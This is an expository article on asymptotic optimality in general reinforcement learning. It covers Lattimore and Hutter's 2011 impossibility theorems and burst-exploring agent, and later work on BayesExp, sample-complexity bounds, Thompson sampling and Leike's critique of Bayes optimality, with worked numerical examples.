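# Lattimore and Hutter on asymptotically optimal agents in general reinforcement learning

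## The question before 2011 and the two definitions of eventual optimality

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn from reward. The agent acts, receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and must learn from these numbers which actions lead to more reward. Most of the theory assumes that the world has finitely many situations, that these keep recurring, and that the agent can undo any mistake. General reinforcement learning drops these assumptions, which makes it unclear what, if anything, can be guaranteed about a learning agent.

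In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter asked whether an agent that starts with no knowledge of its world can be certain to act optimally in the end, whatever world it is in. The agent has to explore at first, so nobody can expect it to act optimally from the first step. "Asymptotically" optimal means optimal in the limit as time goes to infinity. They defined a strong and a weak version of this property, and proved that no deterministic agent satisfies the strong one, while an uncomputable agent satisfies the weak one under some conditions.

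### Actions, rewards and value

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. An environment is a rule that fixes the next observation and reward, or their probabilities, given the history and the latest action. A policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action based on the whole history. It is deterministic if the history fixes the action, and randomised if the history fixes only the probabilities. A policy covers the agent's entire life, including learning, so "try both levers for a hundred steps, then keep to the better one" is a single policy.

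The general reinforcement learning setting has no list of states and no restarts. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an environment that shows the agent nothing and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent correctly labels the number of the current time step "prime" or "composite". No situation in this environment ever repeats. Textbook algorithms mostly rely on visiting every state many times and on ergodicity, roughly the assumption that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

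Since rewards arrive forever, their plain sum could be infinite. A discount function therefore gives the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k \geq 0$, chosen so that the weights have a finite total. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the weight still to come from step $t$ onward. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right],$$

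and $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy could have from that same history. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps every value between 0 and 1. Without it all values would shrink to zero as the weights ran out, and every policy would look optimal in the limit.

How far ahead such an agent looks depends on the weights. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that carry all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight:

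$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

With geometric discounting, the usual choice, and $\gamma_k = 0.9^k$, the remaining weight at step $t$ is $\Gamma_t = 10 \cdot 0.9^t$, and the next reward carries a tenth of it. The next 22 steps carry 90% of the weight and the next 44 carry 99%, whether the agent is at step 10 or at step ten million. Other discount functions produce a horizon that grows. With $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$ the remaining weight is $1/t$, so 90% of it lies within the next 900 steps at step 100, and within the next 90,000 at step 10,000. Lattimore and Hutter allowed for growing horizons partly because people tend to become less short-sighted as they get older, and partly because the existence of an asymptotically optimal agent depends on the horizon.

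### Why all computable environments

An optimality guarantee is stronger when it covers a larger class of environments. But Hutter had already warned in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that covering all environments leads "at best to negative results", because a learner needs some structure to find. He proposed including every environment that a computer program can describe, which assumes that structure exists without assuming what kind.

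Lattimore and Hutter defended the choice of computable environments with the Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine can compute anything that is intuitively computable. Applied to physics, the thesis implies that the universe is computable, perhaps with the help of random noise. If so, computable environments are the largest class worth considering. Leike adds that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy holds only a finite amount of information. These arguments don't prove that the universe is computable, but they make it hard to dismiss the class as too narrow. In their theorems, Lattimore and Hutter considered only deterministic computable environments, where the mathematics is simpler and the results are already hard enough.

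The class is also very hard to learn in. Some environments behave one way for a billion steps and differently from then on, since a short program can count to a billion. Others contain locks that open only after a particular long sequence of actions, or traps, which are situations with poor rewards that no action can escape. An agent never knows whether it has seen the last surprise, and this causes most of the difficulty in what follows.

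### AIXI, and why it stops exploring

Before 2011 the natural candidate for an agent that copes with all this was AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior that gives each computable environment $\nu$ a degree of belief proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. An environment that needs ten more bits than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of the belief. Bayes' rule then shifts belief towards the environments that predicted the observations well, and AIXI takes whichever action has the highest expected value under its current beliefs. Hutter meant it as a definition of ideal behaviour, and no computer can run it, because nothing can compute these beliefs exactly.

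Hutter's survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) lists the senses in which AIXI is optimal. One of them is that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, so it does not distinguish AIXI from other agents. Asymptotic optimality would have been a much stronger property, and Hutter conjectured in his 2004 book that AIXI had the weak form of it.

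Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. His result covers any Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over the computable environments, so choosing a better prior does not help. The proof, in Leike's version, starts from an environment with two actions. One is safe and gives a reward of 1/2. The other starts a period without reward that takes up nearly all of the agent's effective horizon, and a larger share of it the later the period begins.

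Suppose a Bayesian agent went on such excursions infinitely often. A Bayesian agent learns, in the limit, what its own policy is worth, so its estimate of that value at the start of late excursions would have to approach zero. But the true environment is deterministic and never contradicts the evidence, so the agent's belief in it never falls below its prior weight $w$. Staying put is worth 1/2 in that environment, so the best available plan always has an expected value of at least $w/2$. This contradicts the estimate approaching zero, so the agent makes no more excursions after some step $t_0$.

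Now suppose the environment differs after $t_0$, so that the neglected action leads to a reward of 1 from then on. The agent's history is the same, so it behaves as before and collects 1/2 forever when it could have had 1. It has learned the value of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of the others. Orseau named this the "good enough effect".

Cohen and colleagues give a small numerical version, again with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from that step on, or else 0 forever. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to the case where action 1 gives 0 forever and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each possible $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. The agent discounts future rewards with a discount factor of 0.9.

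If the agent never touches action 1, its expected value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries action 1 once, at step 0, and keeps to it only if it pays. With probability 1/4 it has found a reward of 1 for life. Otherwise it has lost one step and goes back to action 0, which leaves it with $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The expected value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

so the Bayesian agent should explore at the start.

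Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every $i$ up to 100, and the probability of "forever" rises to 102/103. Even if one grants the agent full reward in all the remaining cases, another attempt is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

less than the 0.5 from staying put. Waiting does not help, since action 0 brings no news about action 1, and the agent never tries again. Step 100 is a generous choice, in fact. A failed attempt costs 0.05 and a successful one gains 0.5, so an attempt needs better than one chance in eleven to pay for itself, and a failure at step 9 already pushes the odds below that. If action 1 starts to pay at step 1,000, this agent will miss it.

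In the journal version of his paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau called this behaviour "still the most rational one". By the agent's own beliefs he is right, because no other plan has a higher expected reward. But asymptotic optimality has to hold in each environment, including those the agent considers very unlikely, and a fixed prior combined with discounting leaves the agent no reason to keep giving up reward to test such possibilities. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore explore more than its own expected reward would justify.

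### Strong and weak

Both definitions concern the gap between the best possible value and the value of the agent's policy, along the history that the agent itself produces. Write $\Delta_t(\mu) = V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ for the gap at step $t$ in environment $\mu$. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class $\mathcal{M}$ if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

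$$\Delta_t(\mu) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if, again in every environment of the class, the running average of the gap goes to zero:

$$\frac{\Delta_1(\mu) + \Delta_2(\mu) + \dots + \Delta_n(\mu)}{n} \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

When chance is involved, the limit must hold with probability 1. The strong property implies the weak one. A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes infinitely often, provided the share of time they take up shrinks to zero. Lattimore and Hutter admit that the averaging looks somewhat arbitrary and that one could demand far fewer errors. They chose the most lenient version that still made sense to them, and even this was too demanding for some discount functions. Orseau's agent lacks even the weak property, because its gap stays at 1/2 and so the average does too.

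A two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with fixed odds, shows the difference between strong and weak optimality. In Cohen and colleagues' version, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and arm 0 does so with probability 1/3; otherwise the reward is 0. The best policy always pulls arm 1 and has value 2/3. Strong optimality requires the probability of pulling arm 1 to approach 1, while weak optimality only requires the fraction of pulls that go to arm 1 to approach 1.

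Suppose an agent pulls arm 1 except at steps that are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). It pulls the worse arm only 20 times in its first million steps, a negligible share, so it meets the weak standard in this bandit. But with a discount factor of 0.9, its value at each of those steps is below the best possible by at least a tenth of 1/3, about 0.033. This shortfall recurs less and less often but never drops below that amount, so the agent fails the strong standard.

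A randomised agent, by contrast, can pull the worse arm infinitely often and still be strongly optimal here. If it pulls that arm with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, independently each time, it will do so infinitely often because the sum of $1/t$ diverges. But value is an expectation over the agent's own future coin tosses, and the expected loss goes to zero. The distinction between deterministic and randomised policies matters a good deal for interpreting the 2011 impossibility result.

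Hutter had earlier worked with a stricter property, called self-optimising. In the discounted form that Lattimore and Hutter compare with their own, a policy is self-optimising if the gap vanishes on every infinite history, including histories the policy would never produce. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class of environments, then the Bayesian agent for that class is too. Together with Orseau's result, this means that no policy is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments.

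### The gap starts from where the agent stands

In both definitions the best possible value, $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$, depends on the history so far, so the agent is compared with the best that any policy could do from its present position, however it got there. Suppose the agent enters a trap where every reward is 0 forever. Every policy has value 0 from inside the trap, so the gap between the best possible value and the agent's stays at zero, and the agent counts as optimal.

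Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent would count as optimal under either definition even if it actively steered into an inescapable "hell" state. They say this problem seems unavoidable for learning algorithms when some mistakes are permanent.

Leike describes an environment in which the first action determines all later reward: one choice leads to reward 1 forever, the other to reward 0 forever. In a second environment, the two choices are swapped. Both environments are computable, and the agent has no information before it moves, so no policy can be sure of the good outcome in both. No agent can therefore meet a standard that compares it with what was possible at the start. Regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy from the beginning, is such a standard, and Leike rules it out for general environments for this reason. Asymptotic optimality disregards the first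 move and requires only that the agent act well afterwards, so an agent stuck with reward 0 forever meets it whatever it does. The destruction theorems that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 concern what an agent does to itself in meeting even this lower standard.

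## The 2011 theorems: what no agent can do, and an agent that explores in bursts

Lattimore and Hutter state their negative results as one theorem with three parts, all about the class of deterministic computable environments. For any computable discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, and no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For the far-sighted discount weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, no policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal. The paper defines a policy as a function from histories to actions, so the theorem covers only deterministic policies. Leike stresses that this restriction matters for the results on strong optimality and on the far-sighted weights.

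The proofs follow a common pattern. They assume that a policy $\pi$ is optimal, in the relevant sense, in some simple environment $\mu$, which limits how often $\pi$ can take actions that give low reward in $\mu$. They then construct another environment $\nu$ that gives the same rewards as $\mu$ for everything $\pi$ does, but gives more reward to an agent that keeps taking the bad action for long enough. Since $\pi$ has the same history in both environments, it acts the same in both and never finds the extra reward. All the examples need only two actions, "up" and "down", and no observations apart from the reward.

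### No deterministic agent is strongly optimal

Let up give reward 1/2 and down give reward 0 in $\mu$. The best policy always plays up and has value 1/2, so the value of a strongly optimal $\pi$ must approach 1/2. Consider blocks of consecutive steps, each just long enough to carry more than a quarter of the discount weight remaining at its start. If $\pi$ played down through a whole block, its value at the start of the block would be at most $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{3}{8}$. So $\pi$ can do this only finitely often, and after some step $T$ every block contains at least one up.

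The environment $\nu$ is identical to $\mu$ until step $T$. After that, *up* still gives reward 1/2, and *down* gives 0 until the agent has played it through a whole block, after which every *down* gives 1. Since $\pi$ never completes a block, its value in $\nu$ is at most 1/2. An agent that always plays *down* gets reward 0 for at most a quarter of the discount weight and 1 from then on, so its value is at least 3/4, and the gap is at least 1/4 at every step from $T$ on.

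With a discount factor of 0.9, a block is three steps long. Each time $\pi$ chooses down, its value in $\mu$ falls by at least 0.05, so a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing down, and then it misses a reward that three downs in a row would unlock. The proof uses whole blocks because some discount functions have growing horizons. Under those, a single down eventually lowers the value so little that a strongly optimal policy could keep trying down forever, one step at a time.

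The environment $\nu$ must also be computable to belong to the class. Its program can contain the number $T$ as a constant, even if nobody knows its value. The program also has to compute the block lengths, which is why the discount function must be computable. It does not need to run $\pi$, so the argument covers uncomputable policies too. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some uncomputable discount functions, but they expect such functions to be unrealistic.

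### No computable agent is weakly optimal

The proof for computable policies is shorter and needs only one environment. If $\pi$ is computable, so is an environment that computes $\pi$'s next action and gives reward 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The best policy receives 1 at every step and $\pi$ receives 0, so the gap and its average are always 1.

Lattimore and Hutter say that this part contains no really new ideas. They credit Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence of zeros and ones. To build a sequence that a given predictor cannot learn, one computes its next guess, writes down the opposite digit, and repeats. This method does not work against an uncomputable policy, because the environment would then be uncomputable too.

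Lattimore and Hutter (2011) leave open whether a computable policy that can also toss coins might do better, though they thought this unlikely. Legg had already pointed out that coin tosses do not help a predictor, since one can always write down the digit it is less likely to guess. The same idea works against agents. An environment can approximate the probabilities with which $\pi$ picks up and down, and give reward 1 for the less likely action. Then $\pi$ can expect hardly more than 1/2 per step where the best policy gets 1, so the average gap cannot go to zero. For strong optimality, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) remark in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that a simple modification extends the uncomputability result to randomised policies. Randomness can make strong optimality possible, but not for a computable agent.

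### When the horizon grows with age

With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, half of the weight remaining at step $t$ lies between steps $t$ and $2t$. If finding a reward uses up half the remaining weight, the search therefore takes $t$ steps, as many as the agent has already taken.

This time let up give reward $1/2$ and down give $1/2 - \varepsilon$, for a small $\varepsilon > 0$. Suppose that, for infinitely many $t$, $\pi$ plays down at every step from $t$ to $2t$. During the first half of such a stretch, more than a quarter of the remaining weight is still on downs, so the value of $\pi$ is more than $\varepsilon/4$ below the best. These steps make up a quarter of the first $2t$ steps, so the average gap at step $2t$ is above $\varepsilon/16$. Since this happens for infinitely many $t$, the average gap cannot go to zero.

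Exploring less often does not help. If an agent waits until step one million to start its next test, the test will last until step two million, and by then it will have taken up half of the agent's steps so far.

A weakly optimal $\pi$ must therefore stop making such stretches after some step $T$. In $\nu$, the rewards stay as they are in $\mu$ until the agent has played down from some step $t' \geq T$ through to step $2t'$, and from then on down pays 1. An agent that plays only down from a late step $t$ gets $1/2 - \varepsilon$ on half of its weight and 1 on the other half:

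$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1/4$ this is 5/8. Since $\pi$ never gets more than 1/2, the gap and its average are both at least 1/8 in the limit.

The definition of $\nu$ contains a slip in both the preprint and the conference version. As printed, down gives a reward of 1/2 before the reward is unlocked and up gives $1/2 - \varepsilon$. Under that definition, $\pi$ would receive different rewards in $\nu$ and $\mu$ from step $T$ on and might change its behaviour, so the argument would fail. But the value calculation that follows uses a reward of $1/2 - \varepsilon$ for down before unlocking, as in the version above. Changing one "down" to "up" in the definition fixes the slip, and the theorem still holds.

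Lattimore and Hutter expected the result to hold for other computable discount functions whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Lattimore later proved this in his thesis. As Leike restates it, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal unless the ratio of the effective horizon to the agent's age approaches zero.

### The agent that explores in bursts

For geometric discounting, whose horizon does not grow, Lattimore and Hutter built a weakly optimal agent. It starts with a list of all deterministic computable environments, in any order, then proceeds as follows.

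1. At every step, it finds the first environment on the list that agrees with the entire history so far. This is its current model.
2. At step $n$, it starts an exploration burst with probability $1/n$. The burst lasts $\log n$ steps.
3. During a burst, it ignores the model and chooses each action with a fair coin toss.
4. At all other times, it takes the action that would be optimal if the model were true.

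The agent relies on the order of the list instead of degrees of belief. If the list runs from simple environments to complex ones, Lattimore and Hutter expect the agent to behave much like AIXI, except that it never stops exploring. The agent is uncomputable even with access to random numbers, because no program can list exactly the computable environments or find the first one that fits.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, with geometric discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments with probability 1. Replacing the coin tosses with a fixed Martin-Löf random sequence, one that passes every computable test for randomness, makes the agent deterministic and preserves the guarantee. However, the proof becomes delicate and may not carry over to environments that involve chance.

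### Why the bursts are enough

The proof first shows that the agent eventually settles on one model, though not necessarily the true one. Once the history contradicts an environment, the agent rules it out permanently, and the history never contradicts the true environment. The agent can therefore only move down the list, and never past the true environment. If the true environment is number 500, the model changes at most 499 times.

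A wrong model does no harm if its best plan is also good in the true environment. If the plan brings less reward than the model predicts, the agent will notice by following it, and will drop the model. The harder case is a model that is right about the plan the agent follows but wrong about a better one. The agent's normal behaviour then never reveals the mistake, which is also how AIXI gets stuck.

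Suppose the agent's final model has this fault, and the average gap between the agent's plan and the best one does not go to zero. Then the gap exceeds some fixed size often enough that infinitely many bursts begin at such moments. With geometric discounting, a gap of fixed size must come from rewards within a fixed number $h$ of steps, so following the better plan for that long would produce something the model had not predicted. Bursts eventually become longer than $h$. With two actions, the coin tosses in such a burst follow the better plan for steps $0$ to $h$ with probability $2^{-(h+1)}$. This probability is the same for every such burst, so one of them will eventually succeed. The agent would then have dropped the model, which contradicts the assumption that it was final.

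The final model's plan is therefore weakly optimal in the true environment. The agent follows this plan except during bursts of exploration, which take up a share of its time that tends to zero, so the agent is also weakly optimal.

Single exploratory steps would not do. Suppose the agent explored for just one step at a time, with probability $1/n$ at step $n$. Two exploratory steps would then fall next to each other only

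$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n(n+1)} = 1$$

time on average in its entire infinite life. After some point it would never again try two unusual actions in a row, and an environment that requires three downs in a row would defeat it. Leike states the general requirement: an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore for an entire effective horizon, and has to do so infinitely often.

This is also why the discount function determines whether the construction works. With a fixed horizon, bursts can become long enough and still be rare. When the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, each burst has to be so long that it alone spoils the average. Lattimore and Hutter expected their construction to work, with adjustments, for horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of the agent's age, and they left open the cases between logarithmic and proportional growth.

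Lattimore and Hutter also considered dropping discounting and having the agent maximise the plain sum of rewards, in environments where that sum never exceeds 1. The negative results still hold in this setting, but the positive one does not. The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of discount function, and they had no principled way to choose one.

### What the exploration costs

Lattimore and Hutter give no figures for the cost of exploration. The arithmetic here is the author's own, based on their definition with natural logarithms. A burst starts at step $n$ with probability $1/n$ and lasts about $\ln n$ steps, so the expected number of exploratory steps up to step $N$ is roughly

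$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\ln n}{n} \approx \frac{(\ln N)^2}{2}.$$

For $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ this is about 95 steps in about 14 bursts, or roughly one step in ten thousand. Rounding each burst up to whole steps brings the total to about 102. By step one billion the total is only about 215. The agent's value also drops shortly before a burst, because the burst is in its near future. Counting those steps too gives only a few hundred in the first million.

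The price of exploring so little is that mistakes can last a very long time. Take a discount factor of 0.9 and suppose one wants to rule out a lasting average gap of 0.4. The proof looks at steps where the gap is at least a quarter of that, 0.1, and needs bursts of length

$$h = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.9} \right\rceil = 22.$$

Bursts of that length start only near step $e^{22}$, or about 3.6 billion. Each attempt then has to match the best plan in 23 coin tosses, which happens about once in 8 million attempts. The agent can expect only 2.3 bursts between any step $n$ and step $10n$, so at one attempt per burst, 8 million attempts would take it to a step number with more than three million digits. Very late bursts are long enough to contain many attempts each, which reduces the step number to one with about 1,800 digits.

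These figures are for the worst case the proof allows, and the agent discovers many mistakes much sooner. A burst near step one million has 14 steps, and choosing each action by coin toss produces three downs in a row about 65% of the time. But the theorem covers every computable environment, including those where only one exact sequence of 23 actions works, and it gives no bound on how long the agent may take.

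### Uncomputability and the open questions

The theorems seem to rule out any real machine that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because nobody can build an uncomputable agent. Lattimore and Hutter thought this was less of a problem than it looks, since a computable agent with access to true random noise might still qualify. But such an agent fails in an environment that rewards whichever action the agent is less likely to take.

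Their better reply is that the environment that defeats a computable agent is about as complex as the agent and has to be designed against it, and the world is mostly not like that. They allow one exception, an environment that is itself a learning agent, where each side might need to become ever more complex to keep up with the other. Legg makes the point about complexity precise for predictors. A predictor that learns every sequence that a program of up to $n$ bits can generate must itself be about $n$ bits long, and predictors not much longer than that exist. So a computable predictor can learn every sequence somewhat simpler than itself, and something similar may well be true of agents.

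If we narrow the class of environments to computable ones that a program can list, the burst agent needs only a computer and a source of random numbers. One example is the large class of all finite-state environments with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

Lattimore and Hutter also granted that weak optimality may be too much to ask, and that in practice people care about how an agent behaves early on, not in the limit, a point the waiting times above support. They expected a good standard for early behaviour to be hard to define.

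The paper closes with six open problems:

- extend the negative results to more discount functions;
- settle whether a computable agent with random numbers can be weakly optimal for some discount function;
- adapt the burst agent to environments that involve chance;
- determine exactly which discount functions allow weak optimality;
- prove that AIXI becomes weakly optimal once it explores in bursts;
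- define and study other formal measures of optimality or intelligence.

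## 2013 to 2019: Lattimore's thesis and agents for uncertain environments

The burst agent of 2011 drops a model as soon as one observation contradicts it, which works only in deterministic environments. In environments that involve chance, a false model may survive every observation, just as a fair coin can produce ten heads in a row. The agent then has to weigh its models by how well they predicted past observations. Bayesian agents do this well, but they stop exploring. Researchers then tried to add exploration to Bayesian learning.

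Lattimore took this up in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, his 2013 doctoral thesis at the Australian National University. He studied how much data an agent needs but not how much computation, so some of his agents provably cannot run on any computer. He asked how fast an agent can learn, and what is the largest class of environments in which it can learn at all. According to *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (2017), by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, he obtained asymptotic optimality in the fifth chapter by adding an exploration component to a Bayes-optimal agent, one that maximises expected reward under its beliefs. Lattimore called the resulting agent BayesExp.

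### BayesExp: exploring when there is something to learn

The 2011 agent explores at random moments, whether or not anything is left to find out. BayesExp explores when it expects to learn enough. It measures learning by information gain, the divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones. If $w(\nu)$ is its belief in environment $\nu$ before some observations and $w'(\nu)$ its belief afterwards, the gain in bits is

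$$\sum_{\nu} w'(\nu)\,\log_2\frac{w'(\nu)}{w(\nu)}.$$

Suppose the agent considers two environments equally likely, and one action would settle which is true. The expected information gain from that action is 1 bit. If the agent is already 99% sure of one of them, the expected gain is only 0.08 bits. Surprise would be a poor substitute for this measure because, as Leike notes, an agent that seeks unpredictable observations gets distracted by random noise, from which it learns nothing.

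BayesExp uses a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls towards zero over time, and proceeds as follows.

1. At step $t$, it finds the plan with the highest expected information gain over the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$.
2. If that gain exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the plan for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise it takes one step of the plan with the highest expected reward.
4. It updates its beliefs and starts again.

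Exploration takes up a limited share of the agent's time because the amount it can expect to learn is limited. Under the agent's own beliefs, its expected total gain cannot exceed the entropy of its prior, which is 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely environments. If the threshold is still 0.01 bits at step one million, every exploration so far had an expected gain of more than 0.01 bits, so the agent can expect at most 1,000 of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, each lasts 44 steps, so the agent can expect to spend at most 4.4% of its time exploring. This share goes to zero if the threshold falls slowly enough.

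BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in stochastic environments if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, exploration takes up too much of the agent's time, as in the 2011 paper. BayesExp is deterministic, so the 2011 theorem on deterministic policies rules out strong asymptotic optimality.

### Bounds on the number of bad steps

An asymptotic guarantee does not limit how long an agent takes to perform well. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) showed that such a limit exists if the true environment is one of $N$ known but otherwise arbitrary candidates. They used geometric discounting and counted the steps at which the agent's value falls short of the best possible by more than $\varepsilon$. With high probability, their algorithm MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement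 Learning) has at most on the order of $N \log^2 N$ such steps.

MERL tests candidate environments by their reward forecasts, because its history never repeats and so it cannot estimate how often each action leads from one state to another, as textbook algorithms do. At each step it finds the two remaining candidates, and the policy, for which the forecasts differ most. If they differ by more than $\varepsilon/4$, MERL follows that policy for an effective horizon and records the error in each forecast. It drops a candidate once the accumulated errors are larger than chance would explain. If no two candidates differ by that much, their forecasts are roughly the same for every relevant policy, and MERL can safely follow the best policy for any one of them.

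Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, improved the bound with a version of BayesExp for finite lists. This version compares each candidate with the agent's overall Bayesian forecast. If some candidate disagrees with it noticeably about the results of some promising policy, the agent follows that policy for a horizon. Each exploration adds at least a fixed amount to some candidate's error count, and the agent discards candidates whose count passes a limit, so the number of explorations is finite. The true environment rarely passes the limit, because a Bayesian forecaster's total squared error is small when the truth is on its list. For $K$ candidates, discount factor $\gamma$ and failure probability $\delta$, the number of bad steps is at most of order

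$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\,\log\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

They also constructed lists on which every algorithm needs this many steps, apart from the middle factor, so the linear dependence on the number of candidates is unavoidable in general.

The constants in these bounds are large. With ten candidates, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum value and 95% confidence, the theorem for MERL allows about 11 trillion bad steps and the one for BayesExp about 185 million. These are upper bounds rather than predictions of actual performance, but they show how much BayesExp improved on MERL's guarantee. Neither algorithm avoids the computation needed for planning, which Lattimore and colleagues put at exponential in the horizon even if every candidate is easy to simulate.

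The 2013 bound extends to infinite classes that a finite number of representative environments can approximate, meaning that every policy has nearly the same value in an environment as in its representative. The class of all computable environments cannot be approximated this way, and no agent has a finite bound there. The authors also noticed that in some classes an agent minimises bad steps by jumping into a trap, because afterwards it never again falls short of the best it can still do. They called this a failure of the criterion, "since jumping into non-rewarding traps is clearly sub-optimal by any realistic measure".

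### Thompson sampling: acting on one guess at a time

Thompson proposed his method for bandits in 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapted it to general reinforcement learning. The agent repeats three steps:

1. It draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs.
2. It follows the best plan for that environment for a whole effective horizon.
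3. It updates its beliefs on what it saw.

The Bayesian agent described earlier gives up on action 1 after a failed attempt at step 100, although it still assigns probability 1/103 to action 1 giving reward from some later step. A Thompson sampler draws that possibility about once in a hundred times. Once most of the steps at which the reward could start have passed, such a draw usually makes the sampler try action 1 again immediately. Another failure at step $t$ lowers the probability to $1/(t+3)$, but never to zero, so the sampler never stops trying action 1.

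The theorem establishes asymptotic optimality in mean. In every environment of the class,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t(\mu)] \to 0,$$

where the expectation covers both the environment's chance and the agent's own draws. Equivalently, the probability that the gap exceeds any given size goes to zero. The theorem needs no condition on the discount function, so it covers even the far-sighted weights that defeated every deterministic agent in 2011.

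In the proof, the agent learns to predict the results of its own policy, as every Bayesian agent does. With a probability that stays above zero, this policy follows the best plan for any given environment that the agent still considers plausible, so the agent's predictions for all of those plans become accurate. The drawn environment's best plan and the truly best plan therefore each have nearly the same value in the drawn environment as in the true one. The agent chooses the first plan because it is at least as good as the second in the drawn environment, so it can be only slightly worse in the true one.

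Neither optimality in mean nor weak optimality implies the other. Suppose an agent decides at each step $2^k$, with probability $1/k$, to waste every step until $2^{k+1}$. Its expected gap goes to zero, so it is optimal in mean. But the sum of $1/k$ diverges, so it will waste infinitely many of these stretches, and by the end of each one it has just wasted half of its steps so far. It is therefore not weakly optimal. An agent that errs at every power of two and at no other step is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly but not strongly optimal, though the 2016 theorem does not prove weak optimality.

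BayesExp also explores everything, including regions already known to yield little reward, while a Thompson sampler tests only what might turn out to be best. Leike and colleagues see the Thompson sampler's narrower exploration as an advantage for an agent meant to gain reward, but they report an objection by Lattimore and Szepesvári. In some bandit problems, the most informative action is one already known to be suboptimal, and a Thompson sampler rarely takes it.

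### Leike's case for asymptotic optimality

Leike argues that asymptotic optimality is the only non-trivial, objective criterion for general reinforcement learning, where "objective" means independent of a choice of prior. He reaches this conclusion by rejecting the alternatives. No learner can earn the maximum reward at every step or follow the best policy from the start. Pareto optimality is trivial because every policy satisfies it. Traps rule out low regret, and the class of environments is probably too large for any bound on the time to near-optimality.

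That leaves Bayes optimality, which is equivalent to scoring highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The measure averages an agent's value across all environments, weighted by a prior. Leike shows how much Bayes optimality depends on this prior by constructing one around an arbitrary computable deterministic policy, such as doing nothing. He gives every environment a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. He then puts 99% of the prior weight on the twins.

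While the agent conforms, it cannot distinguish an environment from its twin by observation, so it keeps expecting deviation to go badly. It expects a value of at most 0.01 from deviating. AIXI with this prior will therefore do nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, and it is Bayes optimal throughout. The prior is contrived, but it gives every computable environment some weight, which is all the definition requires.

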